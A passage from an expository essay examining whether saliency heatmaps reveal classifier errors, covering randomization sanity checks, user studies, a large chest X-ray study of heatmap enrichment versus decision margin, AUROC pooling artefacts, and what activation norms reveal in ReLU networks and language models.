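A second version of the test breaks the link between images and labels instead. The researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans labelled with diagnoses. If shuffling the diagnoses leaves a map unchanged, the map does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

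The table shows the effect of randomizing the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the score to each pixel | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse map from the last convolutional (filter) layer, weighted by gradients | Map changed |
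| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs scrambled, object still visible |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients accumulated between a blank image and the picture, multiplied by the difference between the two | Signs scrambled, object still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values dropped at each step back | Map barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map barely changed |

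Training on shuffled labels gave similar results. The gradient maps changed a good deal, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, multiplying by the input explains why the object stays visible. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the gradient. With a white digit on a black background, any weights produce a digit-shaped map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found the same effect, and also that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

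Grad-CAM passed the randomization test less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Under one similarity measure, SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures could have caused the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and an untrained one will too. Both maps may then be correct, in which case their similarity would not be a fault of the method. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they may cause the same problem.

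They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's map highlighted both. In another task, each image contained a digit and a drawn shape, and the map highlighted whichever one the network had been trained to classify. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed.

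This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, although the evidence consists of example maps. It does little to help someone check a classifier on ordinary photographs, where guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for a trained network as for an untrained one, which would name the right category about once in a thousand attempts. Whether the method or the photographs are to blame, such a map can't show that the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should explain a model with a map that does not depend on it, but they doubted that the test is strict enough to choose between methods, since both of their methods passed.

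Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic weakness. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of maps $A$ and $B$ within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is small. A program that ignored the model and drew fresh random dots every time would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their good result. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's score fell, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient.

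Randomization can also leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In one network with connections that skip over layers, the category scores before and after randomizing a single layer remained correlated. A faithful map should hardly change in that case. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can be used to check whether randomization affects a map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

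Researchers still use the test on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied it because the new maps could resemble edge drawings. Maps from a trained and a fully randomized network had an average correlation of 0.278 over 100 photographs, and the regions they selected hardly overlapped. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one of its methods after randomizing the last three layers of a classifier. That fails the 2018 standard, but Binder and colleagues' analysis predicts some similarity when the lower layers keep their trained weights.

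Small changes can also make a method that failed the randomization test pass it. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input to use the gradients of every category's score instead of only the chosen category's. This version passed, but the paper suggests only that its maps might be better.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both versions of the test necessary but not sufficient. That seems right, provided that the randomization changes which parts of the picture the network uses. A map that stays the same through such a change does not describe the network. Passing the test gives no information about correctness, because the test never compares right answers with wrong ones. For example, the two-input model's map $(w_1, w_2)$ passes because it changes whenever the weights do, but it is identical for every input and so cannot separate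 right outputs from wrong ones. The chest X-ray heatmaps of Chapagai and colleagues also passed the randomization test.

### Do heatmaps help people foresee errors?

A person might still learn something from heatmaps that no single number captures. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples that the classifier had already labelled, rightly or wrongly. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, and they predicted the outcome correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest (p = 0.045). The 14 photographs themselves had no heatmaps, so the study measured what people had learned about the classifier, not whether a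 heatmap reveals that an answer is wrong.

Participants did worse than chance at predicting the classifier's errors. They foresaw 46.9% of the false positives, where it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% of the false negatives, where it missed one. When it was right, they predicted this 79.4% of the time. These averages include participants who saw no heatmaps. The paper's conclusion instead gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error, which fits the averages if these figures cover only participants who saw heatmaps. Those without heatmaps would then have foreseen about 45% of the false positives and 30% of the false negatives, while both groups did equally well when the classifier was right. On this reading, heatmaps helped people predict only the errors, and not enough to bring them up to chance.

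Although participants scored below chance, they seem to have had some idea of which photographs were difficult. Their scores on errors were low partly because they were too optimistic. They expected the classifier to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors. Still, participants expected success more often on the photographs that the classifier got right (79%) than on those it got wrong (58%). By the same reconstruction, their predictions had an AUROC of about 0.58 without heatmaps and 0.63 with them. These numbers are rough because there were only eight errors, all involving cats or horses. Alqaraawi and colleagues drew no firm conclusions about separate kinds of outcome, partly because they had not fully balanced the order of the tasks.

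They did notice that when the classifier misses an animal, its heatmap usually highlights very little, which is one reason heatmaps give little help with missed animals. Heatmaps also cannot show the effect of properties of the whole picture, such as contrast or lighting.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of the studies with a comparison, 55.3% found some benefit, 70.2% some null effect and 29.8% some harm; a study with several conditions can count more than once. The results depended heavily on the task. When people had to judge the AI system itself, maps tended to help more if the system was wrong, especially if it relied on a misleading feature such as the background. The maps did not help people predict which of two similar fox species a classifier would choose, probably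 because they looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

When people classified images themselves with the system's help, heatmaps were useful only if the system was right. Several studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the system more without making them more accurate, and in one study doctors with heatmaps diagnosed disease in normal images. This is worse for oversight than no effect, because the heatmaps make wrong answers more convincing.

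In most of these studies, people could do poorly because the map misrepresented the model or because they misread a correct map. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the first cause in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. The researchers simulated an AI system that sorted curves by whether a certain stretch held a peak or a valley. Because they had built the rule, they knew which stretch the heatmap should mark and could make it exactly right or shift it by a known amount. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the system's choices.

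| Share of the heatmap's region that was correct | Average accuracy of participants |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants scored near 50%, the level expected from guessing, while others did very well. The simulated system never made a mistake, so the experiment tested whether people could understand it, not whether they could catch its errors. But if many people cannot read a heatmap that is exactly right, it is doubtful that heatmaps would help them catch errors.

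Evidence from experts remains limited. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts who received saliency maps in addition to other explanations were 81.7% accurate, compared with 75% for those who did not, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

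### Moving the heatmap to the right place

A developer who sees a heatmap on the wrong part of an X-ray may conclude that the classifier relies on a misleading cue and will fail on other data. Training it to use the right part should then make it more reliable. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this using masks that marked the relevant region of each training image. One of their methods, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the mask. Another, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any resulting change in the network's hidden activations.

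The idea worked on artificial images. The networks had to tell one cross from two, and a small box in a corner indicated the right answer in the training images but the wrong answer in the new ones. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got every new image wrong. The methods that moved the saliency map away from the box also improved accuracy on new images.

The connection did not hold on real X-rays. In one experiment, 90% of the pneumonia patients in the training data were X-rayed from one direction, while most of those in the test data were X-rayed from the other. The AUROC in the table shows how well each network ranked patients with pneumonia above those without. Overlap is the area shared by the gradient map and the marked region, divided by their combined area.

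| Training method | AUROC for pneumonia | Overlap with the marked region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask's maps overlapped most with the marked region, but it ranked patients no better than chance. ActDiff ranked patients best, although its maps overlapped slightly less than the ordinary network's. In a second experiment, on enlarged hearts, both methods improved both the overlap and the AUROC. But the highest AUROC, 0.77, came from training on images with shuffled backgrounds, which left the overlap slightly below that of ordinary training.

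A likely explanation is that a misleading cue need not be in a separate part of the image. If two hospitals' X-rays differ in contrast, for example, the difference appears inside the lungs as well as around them, so a network can use it while its heatmap still highlights the lungs. Viviano and colleagues cautioned that their datasets were small and the differences between training and test data unusually large. They also compared whole networks rather than individual answers, so a misplaced heatmap could still be a useful warning that a particular answer may be wrong.

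## Can heatmaps flag the errors of a chest X-ray classifier?

Software that reads chest X-rays often displays a heatmap next to each result, and some users rely on that heatmap. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists who had used such software every day for four years, and 10 AI specialists. One radiologist called heatmaps and confidence levels the most useful information on the screen. One specialist said a heatmap shows "what the AI is looking at".

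If heatmaps can flag a classifier's errors, a heatmap in the wrong place should be a sign that the result is wrong. *TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in CT scans, describes this pattern in six randomly chosen images. Heatmaps for true positives matched the damaged brain tissue, while those for false positives lay over unimportant regions. Six images are far too few to show that the pattern is general.

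In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained two classifiers at one hospital, collected 303,768 decisions from each classifier at that hospital and others, and compared the heatmaps of right and wrong decisions.

### Two classifiers, old and new hospitals

One classifier, DenseNet-121, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. The other, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other through attention. The team trained both to recognise findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, using X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in Maryland. They then tested both on other patients from that hospital, patients from Stanford Hospital and patients from two hospitals in Hanoi.

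Each decision concerns one finding on one X-ray. A positive decision is a *flag*.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test X-rays | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Findings compared | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Source of the correctness labels | Software that read the radiologists' reports | Agreement of three or five radiologists | Agreement of five radiologists |
| Decisions per classifier | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
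| DenseNet flags (share correct) | 19,862 (35.8%) | 480 (52.9%) | 1,160 (43.4%) |
| ViT flags (share correct) | 20,214 (34.3%) | 679 (51.4%) | 1,502 (37.0%) |

Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, so a working alarm would have had plenty to catch.

It would have been especially useful at the new hospitals, because the classifiers made different mistakes there. They still ranked patients with a finding above patients without it, but the thresholds for raising a flag no longer fitted. At Stanford, DenseNet ranked patients by fluid in the lungs (edema) with an AUROC of 0.83, yet it flagged only about one of the 121 cases. The others scored below a threshold that the team had tuned in Maryland. (That AUROC compares patients. All the AUROCs that follow compare right decisions with wrong ones.)

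### Turning a heatmap into a number

To score a heatmap, Chapagai and colleagues first outlined the chest on each X-ray, using a program that finds the lungs and the heart. *Anatomical enrichment* is the share of the heatmap that falls inside this outline, divided by the share of the image that the outline covers:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,/\, \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R| \,/\, |\Omega|}$$

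Here $L(u)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $u$, $R$ is the chest region and $\Omega$ is the whole image. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's total, then $E = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. An evenly spread heatmap would score 1, and one entirely inside the chest would score 2. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. In a tighter picture, where the chest covers 64% of the image, the same 80% would score 1.25.

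The main baseline was the *decision margin*, which measures how far the classifier's probability $p$ lies from the threshold $t$ for that finding:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.2, a probability of 0.5 gives a margin of 1.39 and a probability of 0.25 gives 0.29. Both are positive decisions, but the second is only just above the threshold. Negative decisions have margins below zero, so the team used the absolute value to measure confidence. They also tested a second signal that takes little compute, which I will call mirror agreement. It measures how little the probability changes when the classifier receives the mirror image of the X-ray.

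In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt and colleagues (2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets. None of the advanced scores consistently outperformed the plain softmax probability.

Chapagai and colleagues fixed three hypotheses before the analysis, though they mention no public registration. They expected heatmaps for the same finding to be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, and false flags to have less concentrated heatmaps than correct flags. They also expected that adding enrichment to the classifier's confidence would help detect errors at the new hospitals.

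### Where the heatmaps fell

One group of radiologists outlined the diseased area for 520 findings at Stanford, and another group marked its most representative point. The second group's point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for ViT.

The results varied widely between findings. The hottest point of DenseNet's heatmap fell on 96.4% of the enlarged hearts that radiologists had marked at the training hospital, but on 5.3% of the cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. Size must explain part of this difference, since the hottest point is more likely to land on something as large as an enlarged heart.

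The first hypothesis held for DenseNet when findings were considered separately. Its heatmaps were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. They were not more concentrated for any finding. But the median hardly changed when all findings were pooled.

ViT's pooled median enrichment rose by 0.203 at Stanford, although enrichment rose clearly for only one of the six findings. The pooled median probably rose because the mix of findings changed. At the training hospital, about a quarter of ViT's flags were for infiltration, a vague shadowing of the lung, which had the lowest median enrichment of any finding (0.576). Stanford's labels do not include infiltration, so its pooled median does not include these low values.

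### Right flags and wrong flags

The next table gives the AUROC of enrichment and of the margin for flags. The last column gives the change in AUROC when the team added enrichment to a detector that already used the margin and mirror agreement.

| Classifier and hospital | Enrichment | Margin | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
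| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT, training hospital | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to useless in five of the six rows. The margin was better in all six, though still not good. At every hospital, keeping the half of the flags with the largest margins lowered the share of false flags by 6 to 14 percentage points. At the training hospital, keeping the half of DenseNet's flags with the highest enrichment raised that share slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

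DenseNet in Hanoi is the exception, and this doesn't seem to be specific to Grad-CAM. The team repeated the test on smaller samples with two other kinds of heatmap, LIME and SHAP. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score. SHAP compares the X-ray's score with those of reference X-rays and divides the difference among the pixels. Enrichment computed from LIME had an AUROC of 0.496 at the training hospital and 0.600 in Hanoi. With SHAP, the AUROCs were 0.454 and 0.556.

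### A weight that pointed the wrong way

An AUROC of 0.618 might look like a reason to use heatmaps in Hanoi, at least as a supplement. The obstacle is that a hospital has to decide how to use them before it has labels of its own. Chapagai and colleagues imitated this situation:

1. They split the test patients of the training hospital into two halves.
2. On the first half, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a decision is right from the margin and mirror agreement. They fitted a second one that also uses enrichment.
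3. They froze both formulas and compared them on the second half, at Stanford and in Hanoi.

For flags, the largest measured gain from enrichment was 0.0048, and the highest upper end of any 95% confidence interval was 0.0104. These figures support the paper's statement that enrichment never added more than 0.011. This result is stronger than a failure to find a significant effect, because the intervals are narrow enough to rule out any useful gain.

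Adding enrichment to the formula made its predictions worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, among flags with similar margins and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often. The formula therefore gave enrichment a weight of −0.071, so each additional standard deviation of enrichment lowered the predicted odds of a correct flag by about 7%. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated heatmaps were correct more often, so this weight shifted the predictions in the wrong direction.

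Mirror agreement also transferred poorly to Hanoi. DenseNet's margin alone, which needed no fitting, had an AUROC of 0.685 there. The frozen combination of margin and mirror agreement had 0.669, and the one that also included enrichment had 0.646.

A hospital with its own labels could relearn the weight. When the researchers did this for DenseNet in Hanoi, the weight became +0.348, which raises the odds by about 42% per standard deviation. Correcting the weight's direction prevented the harm but did not clearly improve the AUROC, which rose by only 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024).

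### How a mix of findings can imitate a signal

Much of the difference between Maryland and Hanoi seems to come from pooling different findings. Suppose a classifier raises 100 flags for enlarged hearts and 100 for infiltration. Every heart heatmap is more concentrated than every infiltration heatmap, but within each finding, enrichment is unrelated to correctness. At one hospital, 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltration flags are right. That gives 100 right flags and 100 wrong ones, which form 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong flag.

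| Right flag | Wrong flag | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Infiltration | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Heart | Heart | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Infiltration | Infiltration | 2,100 | 1,050 |
| Infiltration | Heart | 900 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 7,000 |

The AUROC is 0.70. If a second hospital has the opposite error rates, with 30 heart flags and 70 infiltration flags right, the same heatmaps give an AUROC of 0.30. The relation between enrichment and correctness has reversed. But an overseer always knows which finding a flag concerns, and given that, enrichment doesn't help predict whether an individual flag is right.

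Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for this effect, in a study of repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example, the groups are findings and $\lambda$ is 0.42. The AUROC is 0.5 within findings and 4,900/5,800, or about 0.845, between findings, so the formula again gives 0.70. With a dozen findings instead of two, most pairs will usually come from different findings, and the second term dominates.

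The real data fit this account. In Hanoi, DenseNet flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays, but only 58 X-rays had it, so at most 30% of those flags were right, compared with 43% of all its flags there. The infiltration flags also had a low median enrichment of 1.334, so low enrichment went with wrong flags. At the training hospital, the 2,058 flags for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) had a high median enrichment of 1.813, but only 847 X-rays had the finding. To match even the average precision of 36%, the classifier would have had to catch 87% of those cases. That is implausible because it ranked patients for consolidation only moderately well, so high enrichment probably went with wrong flags there.

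When Chapagai and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each finding, the difference between the hospitals nearly disappeared. DenseNet's median was 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi. Across all three sites, enrichment was reliably better than chance for DenseNet in 3 of 20 combinations of finding and hospital, and luck would produce about one at most. For ViT, it was reliably better in none of 23 combinations and worse in six. The margin beat chance in 14 of the same 20 combinations for DenseNet and 18 of the 23 for ViT, so its advantage isn't just an effect of pooling. These analyses came after the planned ones, and most of the separate estimates have intervals about 0.2 wide, so they could have missed a modest signal for a particular finding.

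Statisticians knew about the problem long before. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated a medical test that works equally well at two centres but gives healthy people higher readings at one of them. Pooling the centres' data makes the test look better than it is at either centre if the one with higher readings also has a larger share of patients with the disease, and worse if the shares are equal. Simulations in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) also produced both inflated and deflated results.

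The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined attempts to predict from an AI agent's first steps whether it would fail. The predictors had mostly learned which tasks were hard, so their AUROC was 0.732 to 0.752 when runs of different tasks were pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542, close to chance, among runs of the same task.

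Two other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to the reversal. Software extracted the training hospital's labels from written reports, so the labels are noisy. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that neither the reports nor the software is public. Some flags counted as false there probably mark real findings that the labels missed, and their heatmaps would look like those of correct flags. The direction of the X-ray beam also differs, which is a well-documented cause of differences between datasets. All the Hanoi images were taken from back to front, but 38% of the training hospital's images were taken from front to back.

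### Why the map is not a second opinion

For DenseNet, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat the heatmap as independent support for the score. Its last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 10 × 10 numbers. Write $A_k(u,v)$ for the value of map $k$ at position $(u,v)$, and $H$ and $W$ for the grid's height and width. The network averages each map over the grid, multiplies the average by a learned weight $w_{kc}$ for finding $c$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b_c$. The score is

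$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)\right).$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can first combine the feature maps at each position and then average over positions:

$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v), \qquad M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

$M_c$ is the *class activation map*, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to locate objects. The score is the average of the map plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues set the constant to zero, while *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022) keeps it.

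Grad-CAM produces almost the same map. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the score, and in this network the gradient is $w_{kc}/HW$ at every position. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, proves that the two maps then agree up to a constant factor. The only other difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this agreement on eight X-rays and found differences of at most 0.000015 on maps that peaked at 31.25.

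The score is the sum of the values the heatmap displays, so a doctor who sees a high score and then a bright heatmap may mistakenly feel that two separate pieces of evidence agree.

The only information the map adds is location. On a grid with four positions, the values 8, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both average 2 and so give the same score, but the first map is concentrated and the second is even. Enrichment depends on this arrangement, and for flags it was nearly uncorrelated with the margin (at most 0.15 in either direction). It failed to identify false flags because the evidence behind them usually lies in the chest too.

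The usual way of displaying these maps makes errors even harder to predict. Software commonly rescales each map to its own lowest and highest values before laying it over the image, so weak and strong evidence can look equally bright. This hides the map's total, which helps somewhat to predict errors. The viewer can still see where the evidence is located, but that hardly helps.

The derivation doesn't apply to ViT, which has no such averaging step. ViT's Grad-CAM maps were also much less specific, so the team relied mainly on LIME and SHAP for that model. The AUROCs for LIME and SHAP were between 0.470 and 0.544 at every hospital, so the negative result does not depend on DenseNet's design.

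### Missed findings

Heatmaps did somewhat better when the classifier reported no finding and the possible error was a missed one. For DenseNet the relation was reversed, with *more* concentrated maps for missed findings than for correct negatives. The AUROC of enrichment was 0.351 at the training hospital, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Treating low enrichment as the sign of a correct negative instead gives 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779.

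This is because many of these errors are near misses, where the classifier has found substantial evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin measures this directly, with AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842. Adding enrichment to the margin, with weights from the training hospital, raised the AUROC by at most 0.0076 for either classifier.

Enrichment did help when the researchers used local labels to refit the weights at each site. It raised the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet. All three intervals exclude zero. These are the study's best results for heatmaps, and they show that the maps contain some information about errors.

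These gains may still be a poor reason to use heatmaps. At Stanford, DenseNet missed about 190 of 220 enlarged hearts and 120 of 121 cases of edema, together over half of its 595 misses. The badly fitting thresholds are an obvious cause, and a hospital that has collected labels can use them to correct the thresholds directly, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend. Mixing findings may also have inflated the gains. The separate analysis by finding covered only flags, so enrichment could have helped at Stanford partly by indicating which decisions concerned the heart, where misses were common.

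### Would a more precise measure do better?

Enrichment is a coarse measure. The chest region contains on average 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists marked as diseased, but it also contains all the healthy lung around it, so a heatmap on the healthy lung scores as well as one on the diseased lung. Enrichment can detect a heatmap on a shoulder or on the lettering in a corner of the image, but DenseNet rarely produced one. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, although about half or more of all its flags were wrong.

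Closeness to the actual abnormality might therefore predict correctness better. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, offer some evidence against this. They compared 1,528 heatmaps from three classifiers with boxes radiologists drew on X-rays from the same Hanoi collection. When a classifier named the wrong disease, its heatmap still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. If the heatmap is in the right place but the diagnosis is wrong, no measure of location can reveal the error. However, the study used a single dataset and left three important abnormalities, including collapsed lungs, out of its analysis.

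LIME often disagreed with Grad-CAM about the same DenseNet flag, with correlations between their enrichment scores as low as 0.063, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether such disagreement is a warning sign. They also left out heatmap methods designed for transformers and ran no trial with radiologists.

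## Large activations and the norm of the hidden state

In the chest X-ray classifiers, the total of the heatmap's values predicted errors better than their location did. That total measures how strongly the network responded, and many people take a strong response as a sign of strong evidence. This idea has some basis, because a unit that multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds them up gives a larger output when the inputs match the weights more closely. But its output also grows when the inputs are larger, even if they match the weights no better.

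A "strong activation" can mean three different things. The *norm* of a hidden state $h$ is its length as a vector,

$$\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2},$$

so the hidden state (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The activation of one neuron is a single number in the list, such as the 4. A *feature* is a direction in the space of hidden states, usually involving many neurons, and its activation measures how much of that direction a hidden state contains. Evidence about one of these quantities need not apply to the others. The hidden states (3, 4) and (−5, 0) have the same norm, but both neurons differ.

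### Near certainty about meaningless input

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks can respond very strongly to inputs that mean nothing. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It runs as follows:

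1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$.
2. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it along a ray from the origin. Beyond some distance, the ray stays in one region for good.
3. From there on, the scores are $f(\alpha x) = \alpha Vx + a$. Each score follows a straight line as $\alpha$ grows, and so does the gap between any two scores.
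4. The softmax depends only on these gaps. If the gap between the top score and the rest keeps growing, the top probability tends to 1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two categories have identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition.

Suppose a network has two categories, A and B, and along some ray their scores are $0.5\alpha + 1$ and $0.3\alpha + 2$. The training data all lie near $\alpha = 1$.

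| $\alpha$ | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 0.9999 |

Near the training data, the network gives B a somewhat higher probability than A. Fifty times further out, it gives A a probability close to 1, although the training data contained nothing similar. This high confidence comes entirely from the distance. Dividing both scores by 10 before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect further out, and the probability of A still reaches 0.9999 at $\alpha = 455$. An overseer who rejects low-confidence answers would accept the answers at these distances.

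The paper also analyses radial basis function networks, which don't have this problem. Their scores depend on how close the input is to stored training examples, so when an input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the probabilities become nearly equal.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so nobody can move an image infinitely far from the training data, and the authors say the theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem also concerns unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't show that confidence fails to separate right from wrong answers on familiar ones. CVPR Daily, a conference newspaper, reported the conclusion that a classifier's confidence cannot be used to trigger human intervention. This is too broad, because keeping only the chest X-ray flags with the largest margins lowered the share of false flags at every hospital.

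The theorem also doesn't carry over to language models. Their input consists of words from a fixed list, so it can't be multiplied by 50. Most of the recent models also rescale the last hidden state to a standard length before they compute the scores of the possible next words. The hidden states (3, 4) and (30, 40) then produce the same scores, so a large norm before rescaling cannot by itself make the model more confident.

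### What the norm reveals

The size of a model's activations is hard to interpret, even before considering correctness, because it varies so much between models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 27 versions of open models on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activations were in the hundreds in the Qwen3.5 models but about 700,000 in Gemma-3-27B, and the number of parameters did not explain the difference. In snapshots of one model taken during training, the largest activation rose as training continued. A threshold tuned on one model could therefore be meaningless for another, or for a later version of the same model.

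Within a model, the norm also depends on the word's position. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B the norm's standard deviation was 7% of its mean across the last words of prompts, but 479% across all words. In Llama and Qwen models, the first word can have a far larger norm than the others. Differences in norm between words at different positions may therefore mostly reflect position.

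Aparin and Gaintseva then tested what information the norm carries about a text's content. Using seven language models, they trained linear probes to recognise truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity in text. One version of the probe used the whole hidden state, another used only its direction (the hidden state divided by its norm), and a third used only the norm. The table shows the probes' accuracy on truthfulness for four of the models.

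| Model | Whole hidden state | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |

Across all models and concepts, the norm alone gave an accuracy of 45.2% to 57.9%, close to chance, and removing it barely reduced accuracy. At the last word of the prompt, the norm varied far more in Gemma than in the other models, but it was no more informative in Gemma.

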